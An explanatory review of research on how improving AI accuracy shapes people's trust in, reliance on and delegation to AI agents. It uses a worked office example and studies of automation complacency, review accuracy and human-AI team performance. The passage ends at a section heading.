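# How growing AI accuracy affects human trust, delegation and reliance over time

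## What accuracy, trust, reliance and delegation mean, and how errors add up

Research on human reliance on AI examines how people decide to use an AI system's output, how closely they check it, and what happens when it is wrong. The field grew out of work on automation, in which psychologists and engineers observed pilots and plant operators supervising machines that usually worked. It now covers office workers too, because AI systems send messages, change files and pay bills on people's behalf. These systems make fewer mistakes at such tasks than they did a few years ago, and people may respond by handing over more work and checking less of it. Whether the total damage from the remaining mistakes then falls or rises depends on several quantities that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech, so this section defines them first.

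### The terms, in one office

For example, Ruth runs the office of a small building firm and uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices, book travel and answer routine mail. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, which here are the firm's mail, calendar and accounting software.

The agent's accuracy is the share of its outputs or actions that are correct on a given kind of task, and its error rate is the share that are incorrect. The agent may get 98 out of 100 invoices right but only 80 out of 100 travel bookings, and Ruth can't tell much from either figure about how well it will handle a tax form she has never given it before.

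Trust is Ruth's belief that the agent will do what she needs. The most widely used definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust as an attitude, the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Ruth is in such a situation because she cannot be sure how the agent will handle the next invoice, and the firm's money is at risk.

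Reliance is behaviour. Ruth relies on the agent when she uses its output or leaves it to act, whatever she says about it. Delegation means handing over a whole task or decision. Ruth delegates the invoice run on Monday morning, then relies on the agent for as long as she does not step in.

These two behaviours may respond to different things. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes aids that are always present from aids that people choose to switch on. Accuracy and task difficulty affect how much people depend on an aid that is always present. A small body of research suggests that neither affects the choice to switch an aid on, which seems to depend on trust combined with self-confidence. If this carried over to AI agents, a more accurate agent would change how Ruth treats the work it already does more than how much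 new work she gives it.

Reliance is appropriate when Ruth relies on the agent where it is right and not where it is wrong. She over-relies when she accepts wrong output, such as a second payment of the same invoice, and under-relies when she rejects correct output and redoes the work by hand. Two habits can lead to over-reliance. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, as when Ruth stops opening the invoices. Automation bias is following a system's advice instead of checking other available evidence, as when Ruth accepts the agent's report that a supplier has changed its bank details without checking the supplier's letter on her desk, which shows the old ones.

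The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that Ruth, or another reviewer, detects before they do harm. Some errors are easy to catch because something visibly breaks. A silent error gives no sign. For example, the agent might pay the right supplier the right amount but book the cost to the wrong building site, and every total would still add up.

A firm can also build points for catching errors into the agent's work. With an approval prompt, the agent asks Ruth to allow one action, such as a payment, before taking it. At a stop point, the agent must halt until she decides. A checkpoint is a planned review of the work so far, held while she can still undo it. For example, she might review the payment run on Thursday, when it is still a draft, before the bank executes it on Friday. An escalation rule states when a decision passes from the agent to her, such as when an invoice is above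 $5,000.

### How trust and reliance come apart

Ruth's reliance on the agent will often follow her trust in it, but not always. She may doubt the agent and still let it answer the mail because it is five o'clock on Friday and there are sixty messages. She may also think it competent and still do the wages herself, because she is quick at them and a mistake would be embarrassing. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as "neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance" when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

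Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a fairly clear split between trust and reliance. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering problems written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought poorly of AI's mathematics but used it constantly, because they could do so at two in the morning without feeling judged. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but could check it in private, "so I use it way more than I probably should". Eight interviews show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is, and the evidence of reliance comes from the students' own accounts rather than logs of their use.

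A US Army laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), recorded how much seventeen military aviators used automation during four trials of a simulated multitasking test. Automation was available on every subtask and worked correctly 70% or 90% of the time. The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology and another, after each trial, about this automation. Answers to the general questionnaire predicted answers to the specific one, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation. Use varied with the kind of subtask and, when prompts suggested switching the automation on, with workload. A study of seventeen people could easily miss a modest link between trust and use, so the result is best read alongside larger collections of evidence.

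Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of trust in automation and dependence on it. Across people, the correlation between the two was on average "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings and dependence both rose with reliability, but the ratings rose twice as fast. Both findings can hold because everyone may depend somewhat more on a better system, even if the people who trust it most are not the ones who depend on it most. The difference in rate is the more useful result for studying rising accuracy, because it implies that surveys in which trust rises as systems improve will tend to overstate how much people's behavior has changed. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some work that found a strong relationship between what people report and how they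 behave, and other work in which the two diverged.

### Measuring each of them

Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I trust the agent". Questionnaires like this are easy to use, but they don't all measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared trust scales and found two separate constructs underlying them. Some studies ask about future behaviour instead. For example, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they would be to rely on a system for later decisions. The researchers call this intended reliance and rightly distinguish it from actual reliance, since the two can be only loosely related.

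The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which a person's answer matches the system's. But a match doesn't show that the person relied on the system. If Ruth and the agent both conclude that an invoice is in order, she may have followed the agent or read the invoice herself. Many experiments therefore have participants answer alone, see the system's advice, and answer again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the system's answer.

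Switching to the AI's advice isn't always good reliance, because the advice may be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to separate good reliance from bad, about half of which used a pair of measures introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which participants switched to the right answer, out of those where they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their right answer, out of those where they started out right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

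These measures work better for an adviser than for an agent. Twenty of the 22 experiments used the two-step design, and Raees and Papangelis note that most of them studied one-off interactions and recruited laypeople. Ruth never works out an invoice herself before the agent pays it, so she has no first answer to switch from. An observer can still record whether she hands over a task she could have done herself and whether she later intervenes. But if she does not intervene, the observer cannot tell whether she checked everything and found it correct or checked nothing. *How Can I Trust You?*, on partly self-driving cars, therefore counts reduced monitoring as part of reliance, along with leaving the automation on. To measure Ruth's catch rate, a researcher would have to know where the errors were, which in practice means planting some.

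### How much people rely, and how well

Now suppose the agent only recommends whether to pay or query each of ten invoices, and Ruth decides. The agent is right about seven, and Ruth follows its recommendation on seven. How many of the ten decisions are right?

The answer depends on which recommendations Ruth follows, and Schoeffer and colleagues, several of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), built a framework around that fact. If she follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are right. If she instead overrides three correct recommendations, she follows four correct ones and three wrong ones, and only four of her decisions are right. The quantity of her reliance is 70% in both cases, but its quality, meaning how well she tells right advice from wrong, is the best possible in the first case and the worst possible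 in the second.

If she cannot tell them apart at all, her expected accuracy follows from the agent's accuracy *p* and the share of recommendations she follows, *a*:

final accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

The first product is the share of cases in which she follows correct advice, and the second is the share in which she happens to override wrong advice. If *p* and *a* are both 70%, she is right in 49% plus 9% of cases, or 58%, compared with 70% for the agent alone. When the agent is right more than half the time, her accuracy rises with *a*, so a reviewer who can't spot errors does best by following all the advice, in which case her review adds nothing to the agent's accuracy.

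Better decisions don't prove better judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a random half of the advice from a system that is 70% accurate, and who get half their decisions right. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With one, people follow only 30% of the advice, and everything they follow is correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. A study that reported only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

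The distinction also explains why researchers disagree about what counts as too much reliance. Figliè and colleagues list three tests in use. The first, a test of quantity, is whether people accept advice more often than it is correct. The second is whether they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The third and most demanding compares how often advice makes people wrong when they would have been right without it with how often it makes them right when they would have been wrong.

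Higher accuracy narrows the range of possible results. If the agent is 90% accurate and Ruth follows 90% of its advice, between 80% and 100% of her decisions will be right, compared with 40% to 100% before. Her skill as a reviewer makes less difference, and if she follows less than 80% of the advice, she is bound to do worse than the agent would alone. These figures assume a fixed number of decisions and count every wrong one equally, but Ruth may respond to the better agent by giving it more work, and more serious work.

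### How errors add up

To include those responses, multiply four quantities:

expected harm = delegated tasks × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost per uncaught error

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of errors the agent makes. Multiplying that by the share nobody catches gives the number of errors that do damage, and multiplying again by their average cost gives the total cost. The average must cover only uncaught errors, since the errors Ruth misses may cost more or less than the ones she notices.

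Suppose Ruth at first gives the agent 100 tasks a month. It gets 10% of them wrong, she catches 60% of the errors, and each one she misses costs $100. A year later the agent gets only 2% wrong. Ruth now gives it 500 tasks a month and catches 20% of the errors. Each one she misses costs $300, because she has begun to let the agent handle larger payments.

| | Tasks | Error rate | Catch rate | Cost per uncaught error | Uncaught errors | Expected harm |
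|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10% | 60% | $100 | 4 | $400 |
| After | 500 | 2% | 20% | $300 | 8 | $2,400 |
| Only accuracy and catch rate change | 100 | 2% | 20% | $100 | 1.6 | $160 |

The agent has become five times less likely to err, yet the monthly harm has grown sixfold, from $400 to $2,400. The bottom row of the table shows that Ruth's laxer checking doesn't explain the increase. She misses twice the share of errors she used to, but the agent makes a fifth as many errors per task, so those two changes alone would have cut the harm to $160. Five times as many tasks raise that to $800, and the tripled cost per error raises it to $2,400. With other invented numbers, her checking could be the main cause, or the harm could fall. The example can't show what happens in real offices, but it does show which four things somebody would have to measure there: the agent's error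 rate, the share of errors the checker misses, the number of tasks and the cost per error.

The $2,400 is a gross loss, and a full account would subtract the cost of the errors that people would have made themselves. If Ruth's colleagues had done the 400 extra tasks by hand and let through an error in 3% of them, at $300 each, those errors would have cost $3,600, which is more than the $2,000 by which the agent's harm has grown. If nobody would have done the extra tasks, the account has to add the value of getting them done, which exceeds the added harm if it is more than $5 a task. A fuller account would also include the hours Ruth spends checking. It would look beyond averages too, because a small firm may not be equally able to survive eight errors of $300 and a single error of $2,400, even though the total is the same.

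Three views of how rising accuracy affects people each concern a different term of the formula. The first is that people delegate more tasks as accuracy improves, and that this is a sensible response to a falling error rate. The second is that people stop checking reliable systems, which lowers the catch rate. The third is that trust follows signals other than accuracy, which makes the error rate on the tasks people actually hand over the important term. That rate may be well above the system's best figures if people choose those tasks by how fluent or convenient the system is.

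## The view that better accuracy earns more delegation

An agent that gets 98 invoices out of 100 right needs less checking than one that gets 90 right. If Ruth kept checking just as closely as the agent improved, she would spend a growing share of her time confirming correct invoices. According to the first view, people generally understand this. They notice when a system improves, trust it more and give it more to do, and the work improves because the system is now better at it than they are.

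Simple arithmetic supports the part about checking. Suppose a check costs the firm $2 of Ruth's time, she finds 60% of the errors she looks for, and each one would have cost $100. When the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong, the average check saves $6 and is worth doing. When it gets 2% wrong, the average check saves only $1.20 and isn't worth doing unless the invoices are larger. Lee and See similarly suggest in *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of the field, that operators who rarely look at reliable automation may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure. So people who check less haven't necessarily become careless.

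### Whether trust follows performance

Lee and See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, not as much trust as possible. They called this match calibration and distinguished it from two other properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the agent's accuracy on bookings rose from 80% to 98% and Ruth's trust hardly moved, her resolution would be poor. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Ruth's trust would lack specificity if she trusted the agent equally with invoices and travel even though it was much better at invoices.

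People seem to match their trust to a system's reliability to some extent. In the simulated process plants that Lee and See discuss, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Small faults with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error, which is reasonable because operators can learn to work around a constant error. Trust fell as reliability fell, but not linearly. Some studies found that trust dropped sharply below a certain level of reliability, which ranged from 60% to 90% depending on the system.

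Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find that performance has a large effect on trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found that the robot's performance and other attributes contributed more to trust than the surroundings or the person did.

People's self-confidence also affects how much they rely on automation. In one study that Lee and See cite, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers were more confident in themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. That is sensible if people judge themselves accurately, but they don't always. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

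This kind of bias leads people to delegate too little, and so does the way they gather evidence. Ruth mostly learns how well an agent pays invoices by letting it pay some. If she tried a poor agent two years ago and gave up, she has seen nothing since to change her mind. Lee and See report that people trust automation less than its later performance justifies if it started out unreliable and then improved. People may also be quick to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. On the first view, some of today's growth in delegation may be people catching up with improvements they were slow to notice.

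### Experiments that vary accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomized experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy on data held back from training and the accuracy that participants observed in practice. They measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what people observed. Using both is sensible, because a published score is only an estimate of how a model will do on one's own cases, but the results don't establish that people gave each the right weight.

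In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) asked participants to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate model. Participants trusted the more accurate model more. Over the 20 cases, reliance on the advice did not decline, and reported trust rose among those using the more accurate model. Participants completed the cases in one sitting, so the results may not hold over a year of work such as processing invoices.

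Other experiments compared the effect of accuracy with that of other information about the model. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, included the model's confidence in each prediction and found that its stated and observed accuracy generally influenced whether people followed the model more than its confidence did. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found that accuracy mattered more to trust than how faithfully the explanations reflected the model's workings. People can also tell good advice from bad to some extent. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a study of people learning to spot deceptive text, participants trusted a model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones.

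The evidence for this view is mixed. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) told participants in a deception-detection task that the machine was right 87% of the time, or gave them a lower figure or none. Trust generally fell as the stated accuracy fell. But a stated accuracy of 50% still produced more trust than no figure, even though random guessing between two answers is right half the time. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect, which suggests that participants had trouble interpreting the percentage.

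People may also misjudge accuracy when they watch a system work. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept a system's accuracy constant while participants gave it feedback. Those who reviewed its detection of objects in images thought it got worse over time, while those who reviewed its sorting of texts by topic thought it got better. This work builds on *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), which varied accuracy over time and detected no significant effect on trust. Taken together, the experiments suggest that people can distinguish a clearly better model from a clearly worse one. They don't show that people would notice an improvement from 96% to 98%, which is the sort of change that now matters for many tasks.

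### From trust to delegation

Most of these experiments concern advice, and delegation goes a step further. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 engineering students and researchers in Milan to watch short videos of everyday activities and answer questions about them, such as what happened after a person held a blanket. Participants then saw an answer attributed to an AI system, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said what they would do if they needed a similar video summarised. They could reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate fully. Each person judged seven videos, for a total of 392 trials.

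When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Odds make the difference sound larger to most people, so the raw counts are easier to interpret. Participants chose full delegation in 3 of the 175 trials where they rated their trust 0 to 2, in 18 of the 153 rated 3, and in 27 of the 64 rated 4. They chose to check the output in 59% of all trials, and they kept some control, by checking or rejecting, in 79% of the trials where they rated their trust 3 or 4.

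Participants reserved full delegation for when they trusted the system most, and even then they often wanted to check, which is more or less what the first view expects. Participants in a version with planted errors were also less willing to delegate, though there were only 13 of them. Willingness to delegate rose from one video to the next while trust showed no such trend. This fits the view less well, because something besides trust was at work, perhaps familiarity or fatigue.

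However, Chiatti and colleagues measured intentions. Participants didn't hand over any work, and their choices had no effect on the next trial. Someone who says they would check a summary might not do so late on a Friday afternoon. Records of real use, such as the logs of coding agents, are a better test of what people do.

### Why reviewing a better system can lower accuracy

Human review can make a good system worse. Supporters of delegating more as accuracy improves can use this to answer the objection that even people who delegate sensibly might do better by reviewing everything. Suppose the agent is right in a share *p* of cases. Ruth reviews every case, corrects a share *r* of the agent's errors, and wrongly overrides a share *s* of its correct answers.

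accuracy after review = *p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Review helps only if she repairs more answers than she spoils. As the agent improves, it leaves fewer errors for her to repair and more correct answers for her to spoil, so a reviewer whose skill never changes can go from useful to harmful. Let Ruth repair 60% of errors and spoil 5% of correct answers:

| Agent alone | After Ruth's review |
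|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 98% | 94.3% |

When the AI is 98% accurate, she avoids lowering overall accuracy only if she changes no more than about 1.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the same reasoning in its baseline, which is the payoff from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. If the person and the AI together fall below that baseline, always following the better of the two would have produced a higher payoff.

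The main evidence that this happens is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis uses 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

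The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), but when the people were better, it outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as Ruth would if she reviewed the agent's recommendations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for both. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis compared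 different experiments and did not test it directly.

Most of these systems were older. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The same three researchers ran both analyses, so this is not an independent replication, and AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction with only small human audits. Small studies also reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 may be too high.

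Both analyses support the claim that delegation is mostly a gain, at least when the alternative is a person working unaided. The case for letting the AI work alone is weaker, because it depends on knowing beforehand which of the two is better at the task, whereas the meta-analysts could identify the better one after seeing the results. Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance when people simply accept whatever an accurate system recommends, but someone who holds the first view can agree about the term and still recommend doing so.

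### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that Ruth is a second, weaker judge of the same question, but she often knows things the agent does not. If a supplier phoned to admit that half the bricks arrived broken, and nobody wrote it down, the agent will pay the full invoice, while Ruth, who knows about the call, will query it. She could be worse than the agent at reading invoices in general and still be right to overrule it here. Making the agent better at reading invoices would not remove her advantage, but giving it a record of the call would.

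The argument can also fail when the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of AI as a second check on laboratory hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 20% × 30%, or 6%. Even a system that spots 60% would cut the misses from 20% to 8%. The same arithmetic applies when a person checks an AI system, so a reviewer who is worse than the system can still be worth having. But the calculation leaves out false alarms, and it holds only if somebody acts on every real hazard that either of them finds. Radpour also warns that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the AI, because they then miss what it misses.

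When people and AI make different mistakes, combining their answers helps only if someone can tell which of them is right. In the hotel-review task, if their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time, but together they were right only 69% of the time. In the bird task, the same calculation gives about 95%, and together they reached 90%. The people judging hotel reviews had plenty of room to improve on the AI, but they couldn't identify the cases where they should overrule it.

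Review can avoid this problem if Ruth looks something up instead of giving a second opinion. When she doubts a change of bank details, she can ring the supplier on a number she already has. If the agent was right, she has lost five minutes but hasn't spoiled a correct decision. In the formula, *s* falls almost to zero, so review can raise accuracy however good the agent is. It may still not be worth the time, except where errors are rare but very harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may belong in the process in those cases, even when the AI is more accurate on average, provided they actually reduce the number of such errors.

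Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having both judge all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate subtasks in advance, and the average gain over the better of the two alone was too uncertain to be strong evidence (*g* = 0.22). In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better in studies with some division of labour, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments because those studies may have differed in other ways. For Ruth, dividing the work would mean letting the agent match invoices to orders without her review while she checks that the bricks arrived undamaged.

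## The view that reliable systems make people stop checking

Suppose Ruth catches 60% of the agent's errors when it gets one invoice in ten wrong. People who hold the second view think she will probably catch a smaller share when it gets only one in fifty wrong, because it is hard to read an invoice properly after forty-nine correct ones. If they are right, anyone who assumes she will still catch 60% will overestimate the benefit of a more accurate agent.

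### The job that automation leaves behind

The worry is decades older than AI agents. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) looked at industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She wrote that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. They then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and the job of watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

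People are bad at watching a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators don't closely watch a system that has behaved well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

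Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer's work properly. A plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. The computer may weigh more factors, faster, than any person could follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Ruth can check a single invoice by comparing it with the order herself, but she is much closer to the operator's position when the agent reconciles six months of accounts in a minute.

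Automation can also hide its own failures. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault may hide the fault until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that fills in a missing order number with its best guess causes the same problem, because Ruth sees a complete record and has no reason to look further.

Bainbridge's last irony bears most directly on rising accuracy. Frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice in handling trouble, but their skills fade in a plant where they almost never have to step in, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She argued from other people's studies and didn't measure how monitoring changes with reliability. She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them, so people don't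 always become passive when a machine takes over.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that these overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively.

### Watching gauges in a simulated cockpit

A decade after Bainbridge's paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a PC flight simulation, in four 30-minute sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the main experiment in detail in an earlier report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

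Twenty-four adults simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer shifted away from the middle, and the system was supposed to detect and correct the fault. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the system wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

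For one group, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) for half of these participants and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. For the second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the automation caught about 72% of faults on average, and the groups differed only in whether its reliability was steady.

In the first block, the two groups detected the automation's misses about equally well. After the fourth block, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80% of the misses, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers turned off the automation but kept the faults, so participants had to catch all of them. The constant-reliability group improved but still didn't reach the other group's level, although both had performed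 well when they did the task by hand during training.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device when first using it, and each similar experience afterward strengthens that view, but the view never settles if the automation keeps changing.

This experiment supports the second view less strongly than its reputation suggests. Among people whose automation performed at a constant level, monitoring did not differ significantly between the 87.5% and 56.25% versions, which surprised the researchers. So the experiment shows that steady performance dulled people's monitoring, but not that higher accuracy did. The subgroups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers thought complacency could still limit performance at 99% reliability or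 more, but they didn't test anything that reliable.

An AI agent's steadiness therefore matters as well as its accuracy. An agent that handles invoices the same way every week is probably like the constant automation, while one that changes with each software update may keep Ruth more alert, if she notices the changes.

The test was also easier than the job Bainbridge described, because even the better automation left two faults every ten minutes for the participant to catch. If Ruth gives the agent 500 tasks a month and it gets 2% wrong, she has ten errors to find, whereas a participant with the better automation had that many in under an hour.

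### Why attention moves elsewhere

People seem to have neglected the gauges because they had other things to do, and boredom alone can't explain the result. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to monitor, the participants caught the automation's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. Those sessions lasted only half an hour, about the limit Bainbridge gave for effective watching, so people might have done worse in longer ones.

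Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, based a general account on attention. A person with several tasks tends to take attention away from the one that seems to need it least. If she sees no bad result, she has no reason to return it. Automation bias depends on a similar process. It leads to errors of omission, where she fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where she follows wrong advice.

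The review found that experts become complacent as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome the problem. It also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. Ruth's employer therefore shouldn't expect much from an email reminding her to be careful, or count on a colleague's second look to catch her errors.

On this account, the share of errors Ruth catches depends on her other work as well as on the agent. She may find most of them on a quiet afternoon when she has only invoices to read, and very few on a morning when the phone keeps ringing. Firms that save time with an agent usually give people other work, so a better agent may reduce the attention she pays to checking in two ways, by giving her less reason to check and by freeing time that gets filled with competing tasks.

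It is uncertain how far any of this applies to offices. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* with that question in mind. They observe that this research mostly concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and ask how much the lessons of plane crashes and nuclear accidents apply to office software. They also describe a laboratory experiment with nearly the opposite result. When automation greatly exceeded people's own abilities, they felt they were contributing too little and might step in more often than necessary.

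### Good routine work and bad recoveries

As systems improve, they do the same job more accurately, and people also let them do more of it. Onnasch and colleagues studied the second change in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, though Jamieson and Skraaning have since questioned its method. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A hospital system, for example, might draw attention to symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the drug itself, and each further step counts as more automation.

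More automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation generally did worse (−0.34). They also tended to understand the situation less well (−0.29). The pattern was stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations there were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over, but these figures come from at most six experiments.

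For Ruth, that step would come when the agent goes from pointing out discrepancies to deciding whether to pay. She has to understand the invoice if she is still making that decision, but once the agent makes it, she can go weeks without thinking about which suppliers are owed what.

These correlations show the direction of each effect but not its size. The meta-analysis ranked conditions within each experiment by whether they differed significantly, so a large difference counted the same as a small one. Jamieson and Skraaning used the same ranking in their own work, but say they still have questions about whether it can support any conclusions about performance.

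The takeover result also concerns only one part of a monitor's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which they have to recognise that an output is wrong. After a complete breakdown, the operator at least knows that something has happened, but if the agent books a cost to the wrong building site, Ruth gets no signal to take over.

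### Drivers and recruiters

In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The column presents this as evidence that many people trust machines even after a warning.

We can't tell from the crash rate alone what the drivers were doing. Some may have looked away, as the second view predicts. Others may have watched the object the whole time but wrongly expected the car to brake, in which case more watching wouldn't have helped. Research on partly automated driving doesn't settle which is more common. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether drivers look away from the road more when the automation is on. A crash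 rate for one car also can't show that a less reliable car would have kept people more alert.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua came closer to testing that in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), by giving 181 professional recruiters either better or worse AI to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

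In the experiment with recruiters, a better tool led to worse decisions, which is the strongest form of this view. But this was a single experiment on one kind of work, from before large language models became common in offices. The result should apply best to systems good enough to make people relax but not good enough to work alone.

### When it pays not to check

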